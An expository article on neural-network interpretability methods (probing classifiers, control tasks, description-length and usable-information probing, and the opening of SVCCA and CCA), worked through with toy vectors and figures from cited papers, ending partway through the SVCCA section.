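# Probing classifiers, SVCCA and CKA, and the objection that they treat meaning as geometry

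## Representations, similarity and kinds of relation

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing it through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. Probing classifiers, Singular Vector Canonical Correlation Analysis (SVCCA) and Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) are three methods for studying those lists. A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that researchers train to predict a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun, from the numbers at one layer. SVCCA and CKA compare the numbers from two networks, or from two layers of the same network, and give a single score for how similar they are.

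Miyashita (2026), in *Controlling Logical Collapse in LLMs via Algebraic Ontology Projection over F2*, objects that probing classifiers, SVCCA and CKA all "treat meaning as geometry", with concepts as points and similarity as distance. Miyashita argues that distance cannot express a relation like "a robin is a bird", which holds in only one direction and combines with "a bird is an animal" to imply that a robin is an animal. If the objection is right, these tools could show that "robin" and "bird" sit close together in a network without showing whether the network has the relation the right way round, or has it at all.

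### Activations and the matrix X

A layer consists of units, also called neurons. For a given input, each unit produces one number, its activation, and the activations of all the units in the layer form a vector. A layer with d units therefore represents each input as a point in a d-dimensional space, called activation space.

Running n inputs through the network and stacking the n vectors that a layer produces gives a matrix X with n rows and d columns. Each row is the whole layer's response to one input, and each column is one unit's response to all the inputs. Here, "representation" means this matrix, as it does in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks. X depends on the list of inputs as well as on the network.

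A language model produces a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), not one per sentence, so the "vector for robin" also depends on how researchers choose and combine token vectors. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, for example, Diera and Scherp (2026) put a pair of words into a short neutral sentence and average the vectors of all its tokens. Other researchers average over many contexts for the same word.

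Four small vectors make the arithmetic concrete. They are an invention for illustration, and no network produced them.

| | animal | feathers | red breast | gills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **animal** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **bird** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **robin** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **fish** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row is a concept, and each column is a feature that the concept has (1) or lacks (0). The table for a real layer has hundreds or thousands of unlabeled columns, and its entries are positive or negative decimals.

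### Inner product, cosine, centring and the Gram matrix

The inner product of two vectors, written x·y, is what you get by multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. For bird and robin it is 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2. In the toy example it simply counts shared features. The length of a vector is the square root of its inner product with itself, so animal has length 1, bird √2 ≈ 1.41 and robin √3 ≈ 1.73. Cosine similarity divides the inner product by both lengths:

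cos(x, y) = (x·y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For bird and robin it is 2/√6 ≈ 0.82.

Researchers like cosine because it ignores length, which often varies for uninteresting reasons. But Karlgren and Kanerva (2021), in *Semantics in High-Dimensional Space*, point out that cosine in effect projects every point onto the surface of a sphere, which discards any structure in the distances from the centre. They also explain why cosines are easy to misread. In a space of many dimensions, two randomly chosen directions are almost always close to a right angle, so an angle of 70° (a cosine of about 0.34) is rare and worth noticing, even though 0.34 looks low.

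The Gram matrix of X, written XXᵀ, contains the inner product of every pair of rows in X. With the rows of X ordered animal, bird, robin, fish, the rows of XXᵀ are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 2, 1), (1, 2, 3, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 2). The diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the rows of X, and the matrix is symmetric because x·y = y·x.

Centring means subtracting from each column its average, which moves the origin to the average input. The average of the four toy rows is (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25), so bird becomes (0, 0.5, −0.25, −0.25). The "animal" column turns to zeros, since all four concepts have that feature and it no longer tells them apart. The effect on the cosines is large:

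| Pair | Inner product | Cosine | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal, bird | 1 | 0.71 | −0.33 |
| animal, robin | 1 | 0.58 | −0.65 |
| animal, fish | 1 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| bird, robin | 2 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| bird, fish | 1 | 0.50 | −0.65 |
| robin, fish | 1 | 0.41 | −0.71 |

After centring, animal and bird go from fairly similar to somewhat opposed, though neither concept has changed. Adding a few stones and chairs to the inputs would change the numbers again. Centring is still a sensible default for comparing networks, and *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), which introduced CKA for this purpose, uses centred representations throughout. But Klabunde and colleagues warn that centring assumes that shifting every point by the same amount makes no difference.

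The choice of scale matters in the same way. Suppose a network multiplied the feathers column by ten and the next layer divided its weight on feathers by ten. The output would be the same for every input, but the cosine between animal and bird would drop from 0.71 to 0.10. Kornblith and colleagues show more generally that the next layer's weights can undo any invertible matrix applied to the activations by applying its inverse. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that lengths and angles depend on the choice of inner product, and that this choice has to be justified each time.

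### Meaning as position and meaning as direction

The idea that meaning shows up in the arrangement of points comes from linguistics and is older than today's networks. Distributional semantics holds that a word's meaning shows in the contexts where the word occurs, or as J. R. Firth put it in 1957, "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". Zellig Harris had argued in 1954 that words differ in meaning roughly as much as their surroundings differ. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) draw attention to a second, often overlooked idea in Harris. He thought that when the surroundings of two words differ in a regular way, linguists should state a relation between the words. He never worked out systematically how these regular differences correspond to particular relations, such as the one between "bird" and "animal".

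Computer scientists first took up the part of this idea that concerns amounts of similarity. If similar words have similar surroundings, a program can count each word's surroundings, turn the counts into a vector, and use the distances between vectors to measure similarity of meaning. Karlgren and Kanerva trace this picture back to H. P. Luhn, who imagined topics lying closer together in a many-dimensional array the more they share. They also quote Hinrich Schütze's summary of the Word Space model: "semantically related words are close, unrelated words are distant". The model is attractive because similarity between words comes in degrees, as distance does. A system that has learned about horses can make decent predictions about donkeys because their vectors lie close together.

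*Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, 2026) rates ten mathematical frameworks by what they do with concepts. It lists similarity, categorisation and analogy among the things that geometry supports naturally, and inference among those that need extra machinery.

Word vectors turned out to capture relations between words as well as similarity. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". The step from man to woman seemed roughly the same as the step from king to queen, so that a *direction* in the space stood for gender. It is unclear how far this generalises. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75% on the original kind of analogy test and under 30% on a larger and broader one.

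The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea from word vectors to the layers of neural networks. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, put it informally as the idea that networks represent high-level concepts as directions in some representation space. The version that made the phrase popular is in Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where each feature f of the input has its own direction W_f, and the activation vector is a weighted sum

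x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

with each weight giving the strength of that feature in the input. The toy vectors have this form, with the four axes as the directions. The directions need not be the axes, however, and there may be more of them than there are units, since a space of many dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles. Elhage and colleagues call this crowding superposition.

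The linear representation hypothesis comes in a strong form (all the features that networks use are directions) and a weak form (some are). The strong form looks false. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, among them language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is much harder to refute. Lee and colleagues count 5 papers using the phrase by the end of 2022 and 612 by the end of 2025. Yao and colleagues add that "represented linearly" covers several claims. It can mean that the step between paired concepts, such as king and queen, is constant; that a weighted sum of the activations recovers the property, which is what a linear probe tests; or that the activation vector is a sum of feature directions. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

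Position and direction are easy to confuse because both are "geometry", but they differ in a way that matters for the objection. The distance from man to woman equals the distance from woman to man, but the direction from man to woman is the opposite of the direction back.

### Two questions about similarity

People also run together two quite different questions when they talk about similarity in networks.

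One kind of relation is between concepts inside a single representation. Comparing the rows of one matrix X can show, for example, whether robin is closer to bird than to fish. Each row represents an input, and the result is a table with an entry for every pair of inputs. Probes also belong here because they work on one X, although they look for a property and need not measure similarity.

The other kind of relation is between two whole representations. Indexes such as SVCCA and CKA measure how similar a representation X from one network is to a representation Y from another, when both are built from the same inputs in the same order. The columns of X need not correspond to those of Y, and X and Y can have different numbers of columns. The result is a single number for the whole comparison, so it doesn't describe how either network represents robins in particular.

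The toy vectors show how much the two questions can differ. Let Y be the same four concepts with the order of the columns reversed, so that animal is (0, 0, 0, 1) and robin is (0, 1, 1, 1). The cosine between animal in X and animal in Y is 0, as if the two networks had nothing in common. But the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, and the Gram matrices of X and Y are identical, so the four concepts are related to one another in the same way in both networks. Kornblith and colleagues build CKA on this observation. They answer the second question by way of the first, making a table of the similarities inside each representation and then comparing the two tables. This is close to what the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman called a second-order isomorphism in 1970.

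"Similarity is symmetric" can mean that robin is as similar to bird as bird is to robin, or that network A is as similar to network B as B is to A. Miyashita criticizes probes, CKA and SVCCA together, so the objection involves both kinds of symmetry. Only the first kind bears directly on whether a network represents that a robin is a bird, rather than that a bird is a robin.

### Symmetric, asymmetric and transitive relations

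A relation is *symmetric* if it always holds in both directions. If Ann is married to Ben, Ben is married to Ann. Cao and colleagues give the example of antonyms: "hot" is the opposite of "cold", and "cold" of "hot". A relation is *asymmetric* if it never holds in both directions, like "is a parent of". Many relations are neither. Ann may like Ben without Ben liking her, or they may like each other.

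A relation is *transitive* if, whenever it holds from a to b and from b to c, it also holds from a to c. "Is taller than" is transitive, but "is a parent of" is not, since a parent's parent is a grandparent. Part–whole relations are less clear-cut. A violinist's finger is part of the violinist, and the violinist is part of the orchestra, but few people would call the finger part of the orchestra. Cao and colleagues therefore treat part–whole as asymmetric but not transitive.

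"Close in meaning to" is symmetric but not transitive. Karlgren and Kanerva give the example of "glass", which is close to "gin" (people drink gin from a glass) and to "silicate" (the material), although "gin" and "silicate" are almost unrelated. This is common in high-dimensional spaces. If B and C are each at 70° from A, both are notable neighbours of A, but you can infer almost nothing about the angle between B and C.

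An *equivalence relation* is symmetric, transitive and reflexive, where reflexive means that everything stands in the relation to itself. Every equivalence relation sorts things into separate groups. "Has the same birthday as", for example, sorts people into one group for each day of the year. "Has the same Gram matrix as" is an equivalence relation between representations, and it puts X and the reversed Y in the same group.

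A *partial order* is also reflexive and transitive, but it never holds in both directions between two different things. "Is a kind of" is a partial order if everything counts as a kind of itself. A robin is a kind of bird and a bird is a kind of animal, so a robin is a kind of animal. The order is "partial" because some pairs are unrelated. For example, a robin is not a kind of fish, and a fish is not a kind of robin. Linguists call the more general word the hypernym and the more specific one the hyponym, so "animal" is a hypernym of "bird". Between distinct concepts, hypernymy is asymmetric and transitive.

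Among the four toy concepts, "is a kind of" holds for exactly four ordered pairs of distinct concepts: robin–bird, robin–animal, bird–animal and fish–animal. The cosine for bird and animal is 0.71 in either order. A symmetric measure is therefore "blind", as Diera and Scherp put it, to which of two related words is more general.

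## Probing classifiers: what can be read out of a representation

A cosine compares two vectors. A probe compares a vector with a label that a person attached to the input.

Researchers turned to probes because a network's score on its own task, such as translation, does not show which facts about a sentence its layers contain. Belinkov's critical review, *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to about 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on fixed word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. They wanted a more detailed test of the vectors than whether the vectors helped some application. Translation researchers soon adopted the method to find out how much grammar neural systems had learned, since these systems, unlike older ones, had no grammar built in. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied probes to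 image models and compared them to thermometers, placed at many points in a network to take readings without disturbing it.

### Training a probe

The procedure is short.

1. Freeze the network. Its weights stay as they are, and no correction from the probe flows back into them. Otherwise the network would change to suit the measurement.
2. Run n inputs through the network and store the vectors from one layer. This gives the matrix X, whose i-th row is the vector hᵢ.
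3. Give each row a label yᵢ, for example 1 if the word is a noun and 0 if not. The labels usually come from a corpus that linguists have already annotated.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the labels from the rows.
5. Score the fitted probe on inputs that played no part in the fitting.
6. Repeat at other layers and compare the scores.

The logistic regression in step 4 has a weight vector w and a number b, and turns a vector h into a probability:

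p(y = 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Fitting means choosing w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average penalty for putting low probability on the true label:

L = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

With more than two classes, W becomes a matrix with one row per class, and a softmax turns the scores Wh + b into probabilities that add up to 1. Alain and Bengio point out that fitting the probe is a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

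In the toy table of animals, a probe for "has feathers" could use w = (0, 10, 0, 0) and b = −5. It gives bird and robin a probability of 0.993, and animal and fish 0.007. The weights pick out a direction, and the probe responds only to how far a vector lies along it. This makes it less sensitive to scale than cosine is. If a network multiplies the feathers column by ten, the probe can cut its weight from 10 to 1 and make exactly the same predictions. (This stops being quite true if the fitting penalises large weights, as it often does.)

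Alain and Bengio put probes at 17 points of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and trained them to predict the same photograph categories as the network. The probes' error rate on validation images was 0.99 at the input, 0.94 after the first block of layers and 0.31 after the last. It fell at almost every step, rising only once, from 0.76 to 0.77. The training objective doesn't require this, since the loss is computed only from the final layer's output.

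They also probed a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it. Its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A good probe score therefore doesn't prove that training taught the network anything, so every score needs a baseline.

### The structural probe

The labels can be structures as well as categories. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for whole parse trees, which link each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. Hewitt's blog post about this work, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The words "the store was out of food" appear in a row, but the chef is the one who is out of food. In the parse tree, "chef" is one step from "was", and "store" is four steps away.

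The hypothesis is that these step counts appear in the vectors as squared distances. Squares are a natural choice because, by Pythagoras' theorem, if every step in the tree moves one unit in a new direction at right angles to the others, the squared distance between two points equals the number of steps between them. The toy vectors work this way. In a tree that joins animal to bird and fish, and bird to robin, the squared distance is 2 from animal to robin and 3 from robin to fish, which matches the number of steps. The squared lengths are 1 for animal, 2 for bird and fish, and 3 for robin, which is each concept's depth below animal plus one.

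A real layer has to carry much more than syntax, so Hewitt and Manning let the probe learn a matrix B that picks out the relevant part of the space. For words i and j in a sentence, the predicted tree distance is

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

and fitting chooses B to minimise the gap between this number and the true number of steps, averaged over all pairs of words in a sentence and added up over sentences. Another probe, with its own B, matches the squared length ‖Bhᵢ‖² to the word's depth in the tree. To score the distance probe, Hewitt and Manning join up the words by the shortest total distance and count how many of the true links they recover. They score the depth probe partly by how often it finds the root, the word at the top of the tree.

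They tried this on ELMo and BERT, two language models of the late 2010s that nobody had trained on parse trees:

| Vectors | Links recovered (%) | Root found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No vectors: each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| The same, passed through a random untrained layer | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

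The gap between 59.8 and 82.5 is the evidence that training put something tree-like into the vectors. Allowing the map B more than 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further gain, even though the layers have 768 or 1,024 units. Hewitt and Manning concede that a deep neural probe would almost certainly parse better than theirs, but they wanted to test a narrow claim about the shape of the space, and a more flexible probe could succeed even if that claim were false.

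The distance probe is symmetric by construction. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) proves that the table of distances determines exactly one *undirected* tree, which shows that "chef" and "was" are linked but not which depends on the other. The direction has to come from depth, with the deeper word as the dependent. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) gives this as a reason to build a different probe, which also predicts the direction and type of each link. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) covers both probes. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) still uses the original, fitting it with a 64-dimensional B and scoring each grammatical relation separately.

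### Random labels and selectivity

Suppose a layer has a single unit and the vocabulary has four words, with activations of about 1, 2, 3 and 4. Toss a coin for each word and get heads, tails, heads, tails. A linear probe can only cut the line at one point, so it gets at most three of the four right. Now give the probe three hidden units of the common "relu" type, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into 0. It can compute

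f(x) = 1 − 2·relu(x − 1) + 4·relu(x − 2) − 4·relu(x − 3)

which equals 1, −1, 1 and −1 at the four words. If positive means heads, the probe is right every time about labels that have nothing to do with language. Testing it on new sentences doesn't help. The same words come up again with slightly different activations, such as 1.1 or 2.9, and f is 0.8 at both.

A linear probe can also reproduce labels assigned by coin toss if the layer has enough units. With the four toy vectors, the weights (1, −2, 2, −2) give the same coin-toss labels for animal, bird, robin and fish.

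Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned the problem into a measurement. They took part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags, and built a *control task* by drawing one tag at random for each word in the vocabulary. Every occurrence of that word then received that tag, whatever the sentence. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can only succeed by memorising them. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. These are the results on ELMo's first layer:

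| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a thousand hidden units to the probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 21 points on a control task with meaningless labels. Dropout, the usual way to limit a probe's complexity, did not reliably help.

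Ranking layers by selectivity can also give a different order than ranking them by accuracy. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that it is easier to tell from the first layer which word is present, and that word identity is a strong clue to the part of speech. They propose thinking of probes as craftspeople rather than thermometers, because the result depends on the probe's own ability as well as on the representation.

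Control tasks have become standard, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the check on probe accuracy, but there are good reasons not to rely on it too heavily. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that a control task forbids ambiguity: "love" has to be always a noun or always a verb. They also ask why memorising should count against a probe, when learning words is largely memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that works by prompting the language model and scored 74.48% on random tags. This made it look like the *least* selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had pointed the opposite way. The problem is that selectivity attributes the random-tag score to the probe alone, when a vector that preserves which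 word it came from already makes that word's random tag much easier to look up.

Belinkov adds that it is unclear how to extend the idea beyond single words, to properties of whole sentences. The general recipe does travel, though: work out what cheap clue a probe could exploit, then build a control that offers only that clue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) is a recent example. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position and nothing else. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Against the shuffled labels, all 50 probes at the layers in question kept an advantage, averaging 0.284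 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. (The units are AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure.)

### Counting bits instead of right answers

The coin-toss probe needed a more complicated formula than a probe for feathers does, and the formula would need more terms as the vocabulary grew. Accuracy does not reflect this complexity, but Voita and Titov (2020) measure it in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*.

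In Voita and Titov's set-up, Alice has the vectors and the labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so a good probe makes for a short message. But Bob also needs the probe, and there are two ways to account for this. The *variational code* adds the bits needed to send the probe's weights, with less precision, and so fewer bits, for weights whose exact value matters little. The *online code* never sends the weights. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, both sides train the same probe on them, and Alice uses it to send the labels up to the 0.2% mark. They retrain and repeat, roughly doubling the data each time. If a probe needs a lot of data before it predicts well, the early portions take more bits.

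Voita and Titov reran the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's bottom layer, accuracy was higher for random tags (96.3%) than for real ones (93.7%), but the variational code was also longer for the random tags, at 267 kilobits against 163. On the next layer up, the difference in code length was larger, at 470 kilobits against 85. The fitting method also prunes units that the probe doesn't need. On ELMo's bottom layer, it cut the probe's two hidden layers to 33 and 49 units for the real tags, and to 214 and 137 for the random ones.

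Description length was also steadier than accuracy. Across ten probe sizes, accuracy on the bottom layer was higher for the random tags than for the real ones in eight, while code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The accuracy ranking of ELMo's upper two layers changed with the random seed, from 97.48% against 97.31% with one seed to 97.38% against 97.48% with another.

Voita and Titov report that the variational and online codes agree, and mostly they do. One exception comes from comparing trained ELMo with a copy whose upper layers are random. On coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the variational code for the top layer was slightly shorter for the random network, at 54.3 kilobits against 56.8, while the online code was shorter for the trained one, at 55 kilobits against 65. Small differences in code length should be treated as cautiously as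 small differences in accuracy.

### Does a layer hold any more than the sentence?

Pimentel and colleagues go further than criticising control tasks. If a probe is supposed to measure how much information a representation R carries about a property T, they argue, the natural quantity is the mutual information from Shannon's theory:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, before the vector is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Apart from sampling error, a probe's cross-entropy loss can never be lower than H(T | R), so a better probe gives a closer estimate. Researchers should therefore always use the best probe they can train, however complex. The worry that a probe "just learned the task" does not apply, because on this definition learning the task and finding the information are the same thing.

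This leads somewhere awkward. Processing data can never add information about anything, a result known as the data-processing inequality. If BERT also gives every word in every context its own distinct vector, which it almost certainly does, someone could in principle work backwards from the vectors to the sentence S. Writing BERT⁻¹ for this reverse step,

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

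Because BERT gives different sentences different vectors, those vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the raw sentences do. The same would be true of a random network's vectors, provided that it also kept different sentences apart. Pimentel and colleagues accept that, in these terms, looking for syntax in the vectors makes no sense.

Their own experiments show the problem with stopping there. In eleven languages, they trained 50 probes for each estimate, kept the best one, and compared BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. In theory BERT cannot do worse than fastText, because the word itself can be recovered from BERT's vector. But for part-of-speech tags, BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages, and in some of the others, such as Turkish, it did clearly worse. For the type of link between two words, BERT did better in every language,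 but by at most 12%, in English. BERT can do worse in practice because real probes learn from limited data, so they miss information that is present but hard to extract.

A reply was available from the start. Alain and Bengio print a picture of a lion next to the same kind of data as a page of hexadecimal code. The code holds more information, but only the picture would get you running in time. Pimentel and colleagues themselves grant that networks may make syntax *easier to extract*, and call for a rigorous definition of ease. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer one. Choose a family V of predictors, such as all logistic regressions. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average loss that any member of V can reach when predicting Y from X, and H_V(Y) the lowest loss without seeing X. The usable information is then

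I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

This is Shannon's mutual information if V contains every possible function, but if V is limited, processing *can* create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the plain text but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it.

A smaller example uses vectors with two coordinates, each 0 or 1, and labels that are 1 when exactly one coordinate is 1. The vector determines the label, so if all four vectors are equally common, it carries one bit of Shannon information about the label. But the best logistic regression gives every vector a probability of 0.5 of having label 1, so the usable information for logistic regression is zero. If a later layer computes the label and stores it in a separate coordinate, the usable information rises to one bit while the Shannon information does not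 change.

This seems to me the right way to settle the dispute, but the researcher still has to choose V, the family of probes. The usual argument for linear probes is that a network's own final classifier is linear, so a linear probe finds what the network could read off in a single step. But Hewitt and Liang found that their simplest probes missed some of ELMo's information about sentence structure, and that more complex probes did better. Either way, a probing result is incomplete unless it names the family of probes. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) extends the definition to comparisons between networks.

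Usable information also clarifies how to measure what a layer adds to a simpler baseline, such as word vectors without context. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives two probes the baseline, then gives one the layer's vector as well and the other zeros in its place. Any improvement must then come from what the layer adds. If one probe were trained only on the layer and the other only on the baseline, the difference in their scores could be zero even when the layer adds something new, because the layer and the baseline may hold different information.

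### Fitted probes and fixed ones

All these methods fit a probe to the property. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, asked how readings change without fitting. Their "passive" probe is a fixed random direction a, and its reading is a·h. In a stricter version, they remove from a and h every component that the network's final layer responds to. Moving h along the remaining directions does not change the network's output or loss, hence "loss-invariant".

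They followed 256 such probes through the training of three kinds of image model. The property was how badly the *finished* model would do on each item. At each checkpoint they also fitted an ordinary linear probe for the same property and tested it on separate data. The figures below are squared correlations between the probe's output and the property, from before training to the end:

| Task | Fixed random probes | Fitted linear probe |
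|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 0.002 → 0.002 | 0.011 → 0.189 |
| Filling in missing patches | 0.001 → 0.005 | 0.062 → 0.201 |
| Estimating how surfaces are tilted | 0.018 → 0.026 | 0.093 → 0.187 |

In image classification, the fitted probe improved greatly, while the fixed probes' results did not change. The fitted probe's improvement must reflect a change in the network, because the probe had to predict unseen images and the same fitting procedure got almost nothing from the untrained network. Reading one random direction among the classifier's 192 dimensions is unlikely to reveal much anyway. Still, the result shows how much a reading can depend on knowing what to look for and having labels for it. Belinkov similarly objects that researchers must choose the property in advance, so they can find only what they thought to test for. The experiments cover only images and one rather unusual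 property, so it is an open question whether grammatical properties in language models behave the same way.

### A statement with one blank

According to *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a probe can show only whether a model encodes something in a form that the probe can extract, not whether the model has learned it. Belinkov thinks absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to support, but relative ones are feasible, such as that information is easier to extract from one layer than from another. A probe's score also doesn't show whether the network itself uses the information.

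The form of the claim matters more for Miyashita's objection. An ordinary probe takes the vector for one input and classifies that input, for example as a noun or as a picture containing a lion. Logicians call this a one-place predicate, a statement P(x) with a single blank to fill. "Is a kind of" has two blanks, and their order matters. A probe for "is a bird" may accept robin, and a probe for "is an animal" may accept both robin and bird, but each result is about one vector and does not relate it to another concept. If the animal probe accepts everything the bird probe accepts, an observer can infer that birds are animals. That inference relies on two sets of labels supplied by people and on many separate results, and it does not show that the network connects the two concepts.

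Hewitt and Manning's distance probe takes two words and gives the same output in either order. Their depth probe can distinguish the two ends of a link, but it scores one word at a time. Testing "a robin is a bird" directly requires a probe that takes both vectors and can give a different output when they are swapped, so some researchers train probes on ordered pairs.

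## SVCCA and CKA: scoring how alike two representations are

A probe works on one representation at a time. Comparing how two networks arrange the same inputs requires a score computed from both of their representation matrices, X and Y.

### Why units do not pair up

The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, even when two networks have the same design and training data. A score therefore can't just compare the first unit of one network with the first unit of the other, the second with the second, and so on.

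Reordering the columns would solve the problem if every unit had a counterpart in the other network. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, note that networks reach apparently distinct solutions and that one-to-one matches between them are hard to find. Kornblith and colleagues describe an earlier search for small groups of units in one network that could replace groups in another. The matching groups in the middle layers were tiny.

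Useful signals are spread over many units. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) projected the output of a 512-unit layer in an image classifier onto 25 well-chosen directions, and the classifier was nearly as accurate as before. But when they kept only the 100 units that mattered most to the best 20 directions, accuracy was lower than with the 20 directions themselves. This suggests that each direction draws on at least five units on average.

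Taking cosines between the two networks' vectors for the same input doesn't work either, as the toy table with reversed columns showed. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) makes the same point about two versions of one language model, where rotating the whole space can lower these cosines without changing the relations among the inputs.

Raghu and colleagues get around this by treating each unit, a column of X, as a vector of its responses to the n inputs. A layer's units span a subspace that contains every response pattern a weighted sum of them can produce. Both networks processed the same n inputs, so the two layers' subspaces lie in the same n-dimensional space, even if one layer has 64 units and the other 4,096.

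### Canonical correlation analysis

A small invented example will serve for all the scores below. Take four photographs and two patterns of response to them:

| Photograph | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Bird, bright light | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Bird, dim light | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Fish, bright light | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fish, dim light | −1/2 | −1/2 |

The pattern x₁ separates birds from fish, and x₂ separates bright photographs from dim ones. Both have length 1 and mean zero, and they are uncorrelated. One layer has two units, X′ = [x₁, 10·x₂], so it responds ten times as strongly to brightness as to the animal. The other layer has a single unit, Y = [x₁].

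Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical technique from the 1930s, looks for the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate best:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Ys), over all weight vectors w and s

It then finds the next best pair whose sums are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and repeats this until the smaller layer has no directions left. If the smaller layer has m units, this gives m correlations between 0 and 1, in descending order.

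We can compute the correlations directly by first replacing X with a matrix Q_X whose columns span the same subspace but are uncorrelated and have length 1, and doing the same for Y. If u and v have length 1, the correlation between the weighted sums Q_X u and Q_Y v is uᵀ(Q_XᵀQ_Y)v. Its largest possible value is the largest singular value of Q_XᵀQ_Y, and the other singular values are the remaining correlations. (The singular value decomposition, or SVD, breaks a matrix into a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation, and the singular values are the sizes of the stretches.)

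To get one score, researchers average them:

mean CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₘ) / m

Some average the squares instead, and Klabunde and colleagues list both versions as standard.

In the example, Y has one unit, so there is only one correlation. The weights (1, 0) on X′ reproduce Y exactly, so ρ₁ = 1 and mean CCA is 1.

### SVCCA and projection weighting

Mean CCA gives every direction in a layer the same weight, even if the signal along it is weak. Raghu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three layers. Layer A has 50 dimensions. Layers B and C each have 200, of which 50 match A perfectly. The other 150 are noise in B, but in C they carry useful information that A lacks. A therefore represents B well and C badly, but CCA produces the same correlations for A with B as for A with C.

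Their remedy is to discard the faint directions first. SVCCA works like this:

1. Centre the columns of X and Y.
2. Apply the SVD to each matrix. This gives a set of uncorrelated directions for each layer, sorted by how much of the layer's variance they account for.
3. For each layer, keep the top directions until they account for 99% of the variance, and drop the rest.
4. Run CCA on what is left.
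5. Average the correlations.

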